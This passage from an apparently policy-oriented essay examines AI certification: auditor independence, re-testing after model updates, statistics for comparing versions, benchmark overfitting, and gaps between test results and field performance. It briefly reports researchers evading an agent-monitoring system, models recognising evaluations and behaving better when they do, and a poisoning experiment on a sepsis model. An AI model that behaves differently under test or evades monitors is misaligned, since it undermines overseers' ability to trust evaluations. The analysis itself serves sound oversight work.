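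Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash found in 2005 that American facilities certified to ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, reduced their pollution faster than others. Deepa Aravind and Petra Christmann later compared certified facilities and found that those that used the standard in their daily work performed better than those that had implemented it poorly. Both kinds held the same certificate, so a buyer who sees only the certificate can't tell them apart.

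Who pays the auditor also matters. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the firms that audited their pollution. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues gave some factories a randomly assigned auditor paid from a central fund, and other inspectors repeated some of the measurements. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particles in the air, when the true figure was 59%. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely pass a factory, and the factories cut their pollution. This is the strongest of these studies because factories were assigned to the new system at random. AI certification mostly resembles the old system, since providers choose and pay their certification bodies, though accreditation provides some supervision.

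A quality audit can fail badly, as it did at the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP). PIP filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved gel, and about 300,000 women worldwide received its implants. Its notified body, TÜV Rheinland, visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice. It never inspected the business records or had the implants examined. The auditors could have seen from purchase records that PIP was buying far too little approved gel for the number of implants it sold. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010.

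In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that notified bodies had no general duty under the law at the time to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records. But they had to act if they saw signs that a device might not comply. French appeal courts later found TÜV Rheinland negligent. The EU's newer medical device law requires an unannounced audit at least once every five years.

The same fraud would be easier with software. A provider could give auditors the test results of a careful, expensive model and sell customers a cheaper one under the same name. Draft EN 18286 requires the provider to identify each version and link it to its documentation, but this helps only if somebody compares the version with the documentation. Without warning the provider, an auditor could ask a customer for access to the version in use and rerun 100 of the provider's tests on it.

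An honestly issued certificate can also give little protection. In September 2013, auditors certified that the American retailer Target met the payment card industry's security standard. That November, attackers got into its payment system and stole the details of about 40 million cards. The audit may have been poor, or the attackers may have found something outside its scope. Either way, customers who relied on the certificate to predict Target's security would have been misled within three months.

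### Auditing the frontier developers

Outside scrutiny of the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models is growing faster than the standards. The law firm Morrison Foerster reported in July 2026 that Illinois had that month passed the first US state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

Some laboratories have already let outside evaluators in. Anthropic announced in October 2026 that six people from METR, a non-profit evaluator, had access much like that of employees. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but can't veto the reports. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations, under which it can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. These evaluators can look for problems that aren't on any checklist. In an earlier three-week test of the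 system that OpenAI used to monitor its own AI agents, two researchers from METR and Redwood Research found several ways for an agent to evade it. However, the laboratories decide whom to admit and on what terms.

An evaluator can report such a flaw without a standard, but an auditor needs criteria to give a verdict. European Parliament Research notes that by October 2026 the Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models. An auditor could use ISO/IEC 42001 to check how a developer manages its work, and the developer's own safety framework to check whether it kept its commitments, but neither provides an agreed limit on how dangerous a model may be. A developer with a vague framework could therefore pass more easily than one that made precise commitments and missed one of them.

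## Keeping the result valid when the system changes

A test result applies to one version of a system under the test conditions. The provider of a learned system may retrain it a month after it passes. A standard therefore has to specify when a result stops being valid and what the provider must do then.

### Four kinds of change

The most obvious change is an update by the provider. Fibresolve is software that checks CT scans for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Its maker added a second model that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. Sensitivity rose from 41.0% to 44.6% and specificity from 86.6% to 88.0%. The versions disagreed on ten patients, and the published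 totals imply that the new one corrected eight errors and introduced two. This is weak evidence of improvement, especially as some of the researchers work for the maker.

An update may also help with only some cases. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (2026) compares two versions of a breast-screening model. The newer version gave its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for the older one. For cancers diagnosed between screenings, where software could add most, the share stayed at about 45%.

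A supplier can also update a model that somebody else relies on. *Beyond overall accuracy*, a 2026 article on tuberculosis screening, describes a new version of Lunit's chest X-ray software. The software scores each X-ray, and the screening programme chooses the threshold score above which a person needs more tests. The median score rose from 0.35 to 0.61 with the new version. At the old threshold, specificity fell from 45.8% to 23.1%, so out of 1,000 people without tuberculosis, 769 would need more tests instead of 542. Resetting the threshold for 90% sensitivity restored specificity, but it was then not significantly better than with the old version. A company that builds a product on another firm's language model can have the same problem without changing its own code.

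Measurements of systems that learn in use are scarce because makers of medical AI generally lock their models before sale, as Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues explain in *AEGIS* (2026). One possible case is software that finds blood clots in the lungs. Its sensitivity rose from 84.6% to 90.9% during daily use in a hospital, and *Artificial Intelligence for Detecting Pulmonary Embolisms via CT* (2025) suggests that it may have adapted to feedback. But both figures exclude scans that the software couldn't process, and an ordinary update could also explain the rise.

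An experiment by Afdideh and colleagues shows the danger more clearly. They retrained a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, on all its accumulated data whenever a new batch arrived. After they added 25,000 deliberately corrupted records, more than all the earlier training data combined, the model's sensitivity on a fixed test set fell from 82.4% to 42.8%. The area under the ROC curve fell only from 0.919 to 0.912, so a provider monitoring that measure alone would have seen little change.

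Finally, the conditions in which a model is used can change even when the model doesn't. Andrew Wong and colleagues reported in 2021 that when COVID-19 reached American hospitals in 2020, the daily share of patients who triggered a widely used sepsis alarm from the software company Epic rose from 9% to 21% across 24 hospitals. Many of those patients were very ill, so the rise doesn't measure false alarms, but staff still had to deal with the extra alerts.

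More recent evidence compares performance in different places rather than at different times. *Independent Evaluation of a Commercial AI Software for Incidental Findings* (2025) cites studies of one clot-detection product in which sensitivity ranged from 82.5% to 95.5%. One study had only about 40 patients with clots, so chance explains part of the range. The rest probably reflects differences in patients and scanners, both of which can also change within one hospital over time.

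### Rules for when a result expires

**Freezing the model** is the simplest rule. The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, limited its 2024 guidance on machine learning to models that finish learning before approval and then stay fixed. The operator can use the approved version for as long as it likes, and the version in service is always the one that was tested. But known errors also stay in service until the developer gets a new version approved. Freezing does not keep the result valid if the surroundings change, as they did for the sepsis alarm, or if the product calls a supplier's model over the internet and the supplier replaces it without notice.

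The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, can **approve changes in advance**. In a predetermined change control plan, the maker describes the changes it expects to make, how it will develop and test each one, and the benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan with the device, the maker can release those updates without a new application. The FDA explains these plans in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), non-binding guidance that it reissued in August 2025.

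One of the guidance's hypothetical examples resembles the invented X-ray system. In it, software moves chest X-rays up the radiologist's list when a feeding tube may be misplaced, and the plan covers retraining for higher sensitivity and support for more X-ray machines. If the maker adds detection of collapsed lungs, it needs a new application, even if the new function works just as well. If an update fails its tests and the maker can't trace the failure to something outside the plan, it must record the failure and hold back the update.

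To have this freedom, a maker must predict its changes and design their tests before the first sale. Eglovitch (2026) reports in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* that only 43 of the 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%, had a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). This may be partly because the guidance became final only in December 2024.

A plan can also fail by letting performance drop too far. Fibresolve's plan accepted an update if the maker could show that it was less than ten percentage points worse than the first version. That is a wide margin for software that originally found only 41% of patients. Small losses can also add up. If each update to the invented X-ray system could be two points worse than the version before, five updates could lower its sensitivity from 92% to 82%. The FDA therefore wants makers to compare each new version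 with the original as well as the latest one.

The EU's AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a **substantial modification**, which is a change after release that the first assessment did not plan for and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. Providers can make other changes under their own controls. These include changes to a system that learns in use, if the provider defined them in advance. However, *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* (2026) notes that the Act doesn't specify how detailed that definition must be.

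New assessments cost time and money. According to *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* (2026), this often leads makers of medical AI to sell models that never change. The reform would add change plans to EU device law, but they would cover only changes that a maker can foresee.

The European rule has two weak points. The provider normally judges first whether a change is substantial, and has a reason to decide that it isn't. The definition also covers only changes to the system, so a hospital's new patients or machines don't trigger a new assessment, however much performance drops.

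CEN-CENELEC's October 2025 draft of EN 18286 partly fills the second gap. It requires the provider to review unintended changes as well as planned ones and, where relevant, to define what counts as a breach of its quality objectives, such as a single event or a gradual decline. The clause on suppliers doesn't require the provider to obtain notice of suppliers' updates, so a provider that buys a model should make such notice a term of the contract.

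The draft is weaker on planned changes. Its subclause on them lists what the documentation "can" include, such as numerical limits for accepting an update, but requires none of it. The annex that maps clauses to the law also omits this subclause. Unless the published edition differs, a provider could follow all the advice on change plans without gaining any presumption that its plan is good enough.

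**Keeping a safety case under review** means treating the test result as one piece of evidence in an argument that the system is safe. Bisconti and Galisai propose that the provider update the argument whenever it retrains the model, the data pipeline changes or operating conditions shift. A rule written in advance specifies which changes need a new evaluation. This approach permits almost any change the provider can justify, and it is the only one of these rules that treats a shift in operating conditions the same way as a change to the model.

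But this work never ends, and Bisconti and Galisai acknowledge that repeating the full evaluation each time can be prohibitively expensive. The provider can also change the safety case instead of the product. If the lawnmower's camera turns out to miss one person in 500 instead of one in 1,000, the maker could write the new figure into the safety case and argue that the risk is still acceptable. Probably only an assessor who returns regularly would object.

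For most products, it seems best for the provider to freeze each released version, get advance approval for routine retraining, and use monitoring to detect when real-world conditions have changed.

### Comparing versions patient by patient

The invented X-ray system flagged 460 of the 500 urgent films in its benchmark. The provider retrains it, and the new version flags 462. Under the exact rule for the 90% pass mark, 462 is the lowest count that passes, so the update turns a narrow failure into a pass. Sorting the films by both results gives a less comfortable picture:

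| | New version flags | New version misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version flagged | 430 | 30 | 460 |
| Old version missed | 32 | 8 | 40 |
| Total | 462 | 38 | 500 |

The new version catches 32 patients whom the old version missed, but it also misses 38 patients, 30 of whom the old version would have caught, so the total rises by only two. If 20 of those 30 have free air under the diaphragm, the update has made the invented system much worse at one of its three tasks. Radiologists may also have learned which kinds of films the old version tended to miss and checked those sooner, and after the update they would be prioritizing the wrong patients.

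The table also shows how little evidence there is of an improvement. When two versions read the same films, only the films on which they differ contribute to the uncertainty. The standard error of the difference is roughly

√(30 + 32) / 500 ≈ 0.016, or 1.6 percentage points

The gain of 0.4 points therefore has a 95% interval from about −2.7 to +3.5 points. If the new version had kept all 460 and added two, the totals would be the same, but the standard error would be only 0.3 points.

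McNemar's test is the usual way to compare the two counts, here 30 and 32. It tests whether gains and losses are equally common, so it would show no significant difference between these versions. A non-significant result doesn't show that the versions behave alike, because 300 losses and 302 gains would also produce one.

The test also has to count errors corrected and errors introduced. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues applied it to Fibresolve's positive and negative outputs, without regard to which were correct. Their totals imply that five patients gained a positive result and five lost one, which gives p = 1.00. The p-value would have been the same if all ten changes had been mistakes. Counting eight corrected errors and two new ones gives a p-value of about 0.11, which still isn't significant.

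A standard can limit new errors directly:

> Among the urgent patients whom the version in use flags, the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound for the share that the update misses shall be at most 2%.

With 460 such patients, the update could miss at most four and still pass. The invented update misses 30, or 6.5%, so it fails. The provider should make the same comparison for false alarms and for each urgent finding.

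This limit can also block a good update. A version that caught all 40 old misses but missed ten patients the old version had caught would flag 490 films and still fail. The committee could allow an exception if an update at least halves the total misses, radiologists have examined the newly missed films, and the provider warns hospitals about what changed. For a system whose answers vary between runs, the tester should first run the old version twice. If the two runs differ on 20 films, a similar number of differences between versions may not come from the update.

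### A re-test procedure

A procedure for the invented X-ray system could start from these triggers:

| Trigger | What the provider does |
|---|---|
| Any change to the model, alert threshold, image processing or a supplier's component | Runs the small fixed test before release |
| A new finding, patient group or purpose | Runs a full test and checks whether the law requires a new assessment |
| A hospital installs a type of X-ray machine that the benchmark didn't include | Tests films from that machine before relying on the flags |
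| Twelve months or five updates since the last full test | Runs a full test on new films |
| An alarm from monitoring | Investigates within a week and runs a full test if the cause is unclear |

The small test could use 200 urgent and 200 other films that the test body keeps. If the old version flags 184 of the urgent films and the new version misses none of those 184, the rate of new misses is below about 1.6% with 95% confidence, by the rule of three. A single new miss would trigger a full test of the update. Staff can then run the new version alongside the old one for a few weeks, with its output hidden, and compare the two.

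Developers can learn about the films from repeated results, so the test body should return only a verdict and replace some films every year. It also has to keep the films out of training. In *Training the diagnostic artificial intelligence in thyroid sonography* (2026), a manufacturer retrained its ultrasound software partly on data from the hospital studying it. The researchers then ran the new version on all their saved scans and counted 210 of 227 thyroid lumps as correctly assessed, but many of those scans may have been in the training data. The 33 lumps in newly examined patients are cleaner evidence, and the software assessed 32 of them correctly.

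The invented system is easier to monitor in use than most because a radiologist reads every film and so finds most of its misses. A hospital with 100 urgent patients a month should see about eight misses if sensitivity is 92%. An alarm set at 15 misses would go off by chance about one month in 75 while sensitivity holds at 92%, and about two months in three if it fell to 84%. Hospitals that pool their results can detect smaller drops. Relying on incident reports would work much less well, because a gradual decline may never produce a reportable event. Afdideh and colleagues point out this gap in the FDA's adverse event database.

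When correct answers arrive late or never, the provider can watch the inputs. Afdideh and colleagues compared 34 features, such as vital signs, between new and earlier patients to see whether their method could tell that a batch came from another hospital. It detected every batch of 500 patients or more from another hospital and raised no false alarms, but batches of 25 were often too small to detect. The method can't detect when the right answer for the same input changes. For example, if criminals start making small payments that look just like honest ones, a fraud filter's inputs may hardly change while its errors multiply.

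Withdrawing a system needs its own rule, because rejecting an update doesn't make the current version safe. Afdideh and colleagues give each new version one of four verdicts (approve, approve with conditions, send to clinical review, or reject) and use a separate alarm for the version already in use. Their experiment with corrupted data produced both a rejection and an alarm, a case in which the provider has no safe version to use.

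For the invented system, the standard could state:

> If pooled results for any three months show with 95% confidence that sensitivity is below 90%, the provider shall switch off the reordering of the reading list within 24 hours.

With ten hospitals and 3,000 urgent patients, this rule would take effect at a measured sensitivity of about 89%. The hospitals would then go back to reading films in order of arrival. Restoring the previous version is a better remedy if the update caused the fault, but it won't help if the patients or the machines have changed. The provider loses money whenever it switches the system off, so somebody else, such as the test body, should calculate the pooled figure and have the authority to enforce the rule.

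## Does passing predict behaviour in use? Objections and replies

Re-testing after each update keeps a result current, but this helps little if good results don't predict good behaviour in use. Critics doubt that they do, for several reasons. They also object that standards committees make decisions they have no mandate to make, and that the standards arrive too late and cost too much.

### Equal scores, different behaviour

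Suppose a developer trains the same model twice on the same data, changing only the random seed, and both copies score 90% on the test. If nearly all the cows in the pictures stand on grass, one copy may recognise cows mostly by their shape and the other mostly by the grass. Equal scores therefore don't show that the copies are interchangeable. The difference would appear only if the test included cows in other settings, such as on a beach.

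In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) used the term underspecification for this problem, in which the data and the test score leave open which of many equally good solutions training will produce. They trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in their random seeds. On the ordinary test, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same pictures, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, more than 20 times as large. The ordinary scores gave almost no indication of which copies would do best on the pixelated pictures.

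The researchers found similar effects in medical systems. Ten copies of a system for detecting diabetic eye disease varied more on photographs from a type of camera missing from the training data than on the standard test. Ten copies of a skin-disease classifier also varied on one skin type by more than chance would easily explain, although the researchers called this result exploratory.

A more familiar explanation for failures in use is that the training data let a model score well by relying on a shortcut, such as the ink that doctors draw around suspicious moles. In that case, two copies trained on the same data should fail in the same way. With underspecification, a sound model with the same score is also possible, but whether training produces it is a matter of chance. So even a version retrained on the same data needs its own test.

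Individual decisions can change even when the overall score hardly does, as with the retrained version of the invented X-ray system. On the ordinary test, pairs of copies from D'Amour and colleagues gave different answers for 16% of the pictures. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) illustrates the same problem in language models with two training runs that both score 60% but share only 20% of their predictions.

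The best reply is *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021), which found that accuracy on ordinary test data and on shifted data rose together across a wide range of models. The tasks included photographs, satellite images and wildlife camera pictures. The relationship was weaker for some artificial distortions and for tissue slides.

These findings are compatible, because Miller and colleagues compared models of very different accuracy, while D'Amour and colleagues held accuracy almost constant. D'Amour and colleagues' experiments also include an example of the pattern Miller and colleagues found. A larger model beat a smaller one by 86.2% to 75.9% on the ordinary test, and by 52.0% to 25.9% on ObjectNet, a set of pictures of everyday objects in varied settings. The ordinary test correctly predicted which model would do better on ObjectNet, but not that it would get nearly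 half the pictures wrong. Such a ranking is more useful to a buyer comparing two products than to an assessor applying a pass mark, who needs to know the actual error rate.

Tests on subgroups, altered inputs and new equipment reduce the problem, but one of these stress tests can't replace the others in a standard. In D'Amour and colleagues' language experiments, a copy's performance on one kind of stress test was usually a poor predictor of its performance on another.

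### Test results and field results

Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, ran a randomised trial of real software similar to the invented X-ray system. The software moves suspicious chest X-rays up the reading list. Earlier tests had found high sensitivity and specificity, according to *Implementing AI innovation in radiology departments in the English NHS*. The trial covered 93,326 X-rays requested by family doctors and other primary care staff at five English hospital trusts, with prioritisation switched on or off by day.

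Prioritisation cut the median wait for a report from 47 hours to 34. However, the median time to a CT scan was 53 days either way, and the time to a lung cancer diagnosis was 44 days instead of 46, not a significant difference. The researchers suggest that hospitals had too little capacity to act on the earlier reports. The software therefore sped up reporting, as a test of prioritisation would predict, but had no detectable effect on the wait for a diagnosis. Staff could see the software's findings on all days, so the trial doesn't show whether the findings help. Faster reading may matter more in an emergency department, where doctors can treat a collapsed lung as soon as they know about it.

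The gap between test and use was much wider for medical chatbots. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and where to seek care. Three language models given the full scenarios named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and did worse than a control group who mostly searched the internet or relied on what they knew. In 16 of 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the person's first message left out necessary information.

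Neither exam questions on the same conditions nor conversations with simulated patients predicted these failures. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. A test that supplies every detail can't measure that ability.

Software development has a similar gap. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four open-source maintainers reviewed 296 code changes by AI agents, most of which had passed the benchmark's automatic tests. The maintainers also reviewed human-written changes that had all been accepted in real life, and rejected about a third of them. After adjusting for this, METR found that they would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed. METR doesn't regard this as a limit on what agents can do. The agents had only one attempt and no feedback, and the newest was from late 2025.

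In breast screening, test results have carried over much better. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested Google's software on 115,973 old mammograms and then ran it at 12 screening sites without letting it influence care. The software ranked mammograms about equally well both times, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.98 on a comparable definition of cancer. Its false alarm rate did not carry over, however. At the threshold the researchers had set using images from 2016, the software at first flagged 11% to 12% of women, more than twice as many as the first human reader did, so they had to reset the threshold.

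Results from routine screening are also encouraging. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* describes a non-randomised German study of 463,094 women, in which radiologists using AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and recalled slightly fewer women. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* describes a randomised Swedish trial, in which radiologists using AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and had 44% less reading to do.

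Mammography probably does well because the test closely resembles the job. Trained readers look at the same kind of image in the test and in practice, and a suspicious result leads to an established follow-up appointment. With the chest X-rays and the chatbots, queues or untrained users came between the system's output and the outcome.

It isn't clear how often tests mislead. Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, list 28 cases in which systems did well on some measure but fell short in use. One is Epic's sepsis alarm, which missed 67% of sepsis cases while raising alerts for 18% of patients. But Mondal and Bhardwaj set out to document failures, so their list can't be used to estimate a failure rate.

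*Deployment-complete benchmarking* (2026) defines a benchmark as complete for a decision if all systems with the same test evidence should get the same decision. A committee can look for a counterexample, such as two X-ray systems with identical sensitivity and specificity, where one raises a flag in 30 seconds and the other takes three hours. A hospital should accept only the first, so the test also has to measure time, as the invented requirement does with its two-minute rule.

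### Optimising for the test

A test score depends partly on the property people care about and partly on quirks of the test, such as which hospitals supplied the films. A provider that trains many versions and keeps the one with the highest score is selecting for both. Suppose true quality and the effect of the quirks vary independently between versions, each following a bell curve, with variances q and k. A version that scores x points above average is then, on average, better in true quality by only

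x × q / (q + k)

If true quality and the quirks have equal variance, a version that scores ten points above average is only about five points better in true quality. As the easy improvements run out, the versions become more alike in true quality, so q shrinks and the quirks account for more of each gain. This can happen without anyone cheating, though a provider can make it worse by neglecting whatever the test leaves out.

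Car fuel tests are a well-documented example. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, found that in 2001 new European cars used less than 10% more fuel on the road than in the official laboratory test, and that by 2015 the gap had grown to about 40%. Much of the increase came from manufacturers getting better at using the flexibility that the test rules allowed.

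*OWE-Bench* (2026) measures a similar effect in AI agents, which work on long engineering tasks and can check their work on visible cases before the benchmark grades them on hidden ones. Of the models scored this way, the three strongest would have received 64 points instead of 48 on the visible cases alone. One software attempt in seven passed every visible check and scored zero on the hidden cases. The gap between visible and hidden scores for Google's Gemini 4 Argon was 35 points, about twice the median for the other 13 models, and ranking by visible scores would have moved it from eighth place to fifth. As with contamination, the effect varies too much between models for a fixed correction.

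Providers can also choose test conditions that favour their model. *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) reports that changing only the random seed sometimes let a small model match or beat a larger one, and that benchmarks with few questions were especially sensitive to the seed. A standard's limit on repeated attempts should therefore also cover reruns with a different seed.

Optimising for a test is harmless, even desirable, if the test closely resembles the real work. A provider that makes its system find more collapsed lungs to meet the standard is doing what the committee wanted. *OWE-Bench* partly supports this reply. On five of the nine tasks whose visible cases resembled the hidden ones, the visible scores were at most 3.1 points too high. Resemblance evidently helps, but it doesn't guarantee a small gap.

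The EU introduced a more realistic laboratory test for cars and began to collect fuel consumption figures from vehicles on the road. A standard for AI could similarly require providers to publish each product's error rate in use alongside its error rate in the test. Buyers could then see how much the test understates each product's errors.

### Systems that recognise a test

In 2015 American regulators announced that software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected emissions tests and switched the pollution controls fully on only during them. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

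Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software to detect emissions tests, but some language models show signs of distinguishing tests from ordinary use although nobody designed them to. In 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes stated during a test that it was probably being tested. OpenAI and the evaluator Apollo Research reported that year that some models misbehaved less often when their written reasoning mentioned a test. The International AI Safety Report of February 2026 described this ability as becoming more common.

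If a system can recognise tests, passing them is weaker evidence of how it will behave in use, because the usual statistics are valid only if it treats test cases like any others. If its behaviour depends on whether it recognises a test, adding more test cases of the same kind doesn't help. Suppose a model gives no harmful answers in 3,000 tests, which would normally support the claim that the rate is below 0.1%. If the model recognised 2,400 of them as tests, only the other 600 are evidence about its ordinary behaviour, and they support only a rate below 0.5%. The evaluator rarely knows which 600 to count, since a model can recognise a test without showing it in its output.

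A model's recognising that it is being tested matters only if it then behaves differently than it would in use. This is mainly a concern for tests of conduct, such as whether a model deceives its users, and hardly affects a simple classifier that detects collapsed lungs.

Evaluators can make tests more like ordinary use and compare the results with a sample of real conversations, provided they protect users' privacy. A standard could require both, and could require the provider to report any signs that the model recognised it was being tested. This should work fairly well for common kinds of misbehaviour, but it works badly for rare and severe kinds because a sample of real use will seldom contain them. For those, an assessor should give less weight to a test that found no problems and more to safeguards that work however the model behaves, such as strict limits on its permissions.

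### Questions of value

Even if a test predicted behaviour perfectly, someone would still have to decide which behaviour is acceptable. Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius argued in their 2021 article *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* that much of the real rule-making under the Act would happen in private standards bodies with little experience of fundamental rights. Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt later questioned whether such bodies have the legitimacy to settle hard ethical issues, such as how much unequal treatment is too much. They proposed that standards should instead require providers to disclose the information others need to judge for themselves.

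The usual reply is that the law sets the aims and standards supply only the means. In Bisconti and Galisai's description of the European system, the law sets the essential results and standards specify reproducible ways to demonstrate them. Similarly, a method for measuring lead in drinking water doesn't determine how much lead is safe.

This is convincing for a clause on the accuracy of timestamps in a log, but less so for a clause on fairness. Suppose hiring software accepts 80% of well-qualified applicants and 10% of the others, whichever of two groups they belong to. Each group has 100 applicants, but the employer's advertisements reached more well-qualified people in group A:

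| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Well-qualified applicants | 50 | 20 |
| Well-qualified applicants accepted | 40 | 16 |
| Other applicants accepted | 5 | 8 |
| Share of accepted applicants who are well qualified | 89% | 67% |

The software passes a standard that requires equal error rates but fails one that requires accepted applicants to be equally likely to be well qualified in both groups. The provider could come closer to meeting the second standard by raising the threshold for group B, but it would then reject more of that group's well-qualified applicants. The AI Act requires providers to look for bias and reduce it, but doesn't specify which of these two measures to use. A committee's choice between them is hard to call a technical detail, because it determines who bears the errors.

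Some people close to the industry accept this. Kilian, Jäck and Ebel write in *European AI Standards* (2025) that the standards require a "value-oriented balancing of fundamental rights" that the EU's Court of Justice may eventually have to review.

Leaving the choice to each provider, as the European drafts mostly do, only gives it to a party with even less of a mandate. Disclosure is better and suits products that people can refuse. It does much less for a rejected job applicant, who can't pick a different employer's software after reading the figures. Where people can't avoid a system, it would be best for a legislature or regulator to choose the measure and the limit, and for the standard to specify how to test against them. Committees could help by marking every clause in a draft that affects who bears the errors, so that the European Commission knows which choices it is approving when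 it cites the standard.

### Speed and cost

Kilian and colleagues also interviewed 23 European organisations that develop AI, with between five and about 4,000 employees. Providers of high-risk systems expected to spend about €100,000 a year on compliance staff, plus 10% to 20% of the founders' or managers' time. A medical technology company put certification alone at over €200,000, and legal technology companies expected annual costs of €200,000 to €300,000. Buying all 35 or so planned standards, at €100 to €300 each, would cost much less, at most about €10,500.

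Most interviewees thought that complying with a single standard takes about 12 months, but they expected to have six to eight months to comply with all of them. The EU has since postponed the deadlines, which addresses part of the complaint, though many of the standards are still unpublished.

These figures are forecasts from a small sample, and the lead researcher has interests on both sides. Kilian runs CertifAI, which sells AI testing, and sits on the board of the German AI Association, whose members would have to pay for compliance. Some established healthcare companies were less concerned because they already follow strict rules for medical devices. Still, the general pattern is believable, because €100,000 a year is a serious burden for a start-up with fewer than 20 employees but hardly noticeable for a company with thousands.

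The complaint about speed is easier to verify. Kilian and colleagues cite a median of 28.5 months from the Commission's request to a finished European standard. On SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark for coding agents, the best models solved 23.3% of the public tasks at first and 80.3% eight months later. OpenAI had recommended this benchmark as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing it and estimating that about 30% of its tasks were broken (*Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*). A committee that had named either benchmark in its first draft could easily have published a standard that required a discredited test.

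Defenders of standards reply that committees shouldn't name particular tests. The general standards that Bisconti and Galisai want would cover methods and records, which go out of date much more slowly than particular tests do. In face recognition, for example, testers still use much the same error measures as in the 1990s, although developers have replaced the underlying algorithms several times. Rules that require hidden test cases, a recorded model version and a stated confidence bound should last just as well.

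But this defence makes the cost problem worse, because a method general enough to last leaves each provider more to interpret. The organisations that Kilian and colleagues interviewed complained that they didn't know what evidence of robustness or freedom from bias an assessor would accept. One manufacturer could document how it had developed its system but was unsure which ways of validating its performance would count.

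Worked examples for small companies would help. The German standards bodies DIN and DKE are also working on standards that software can read and partly carry out, which could make it much cheaper to repeat a test after every update.
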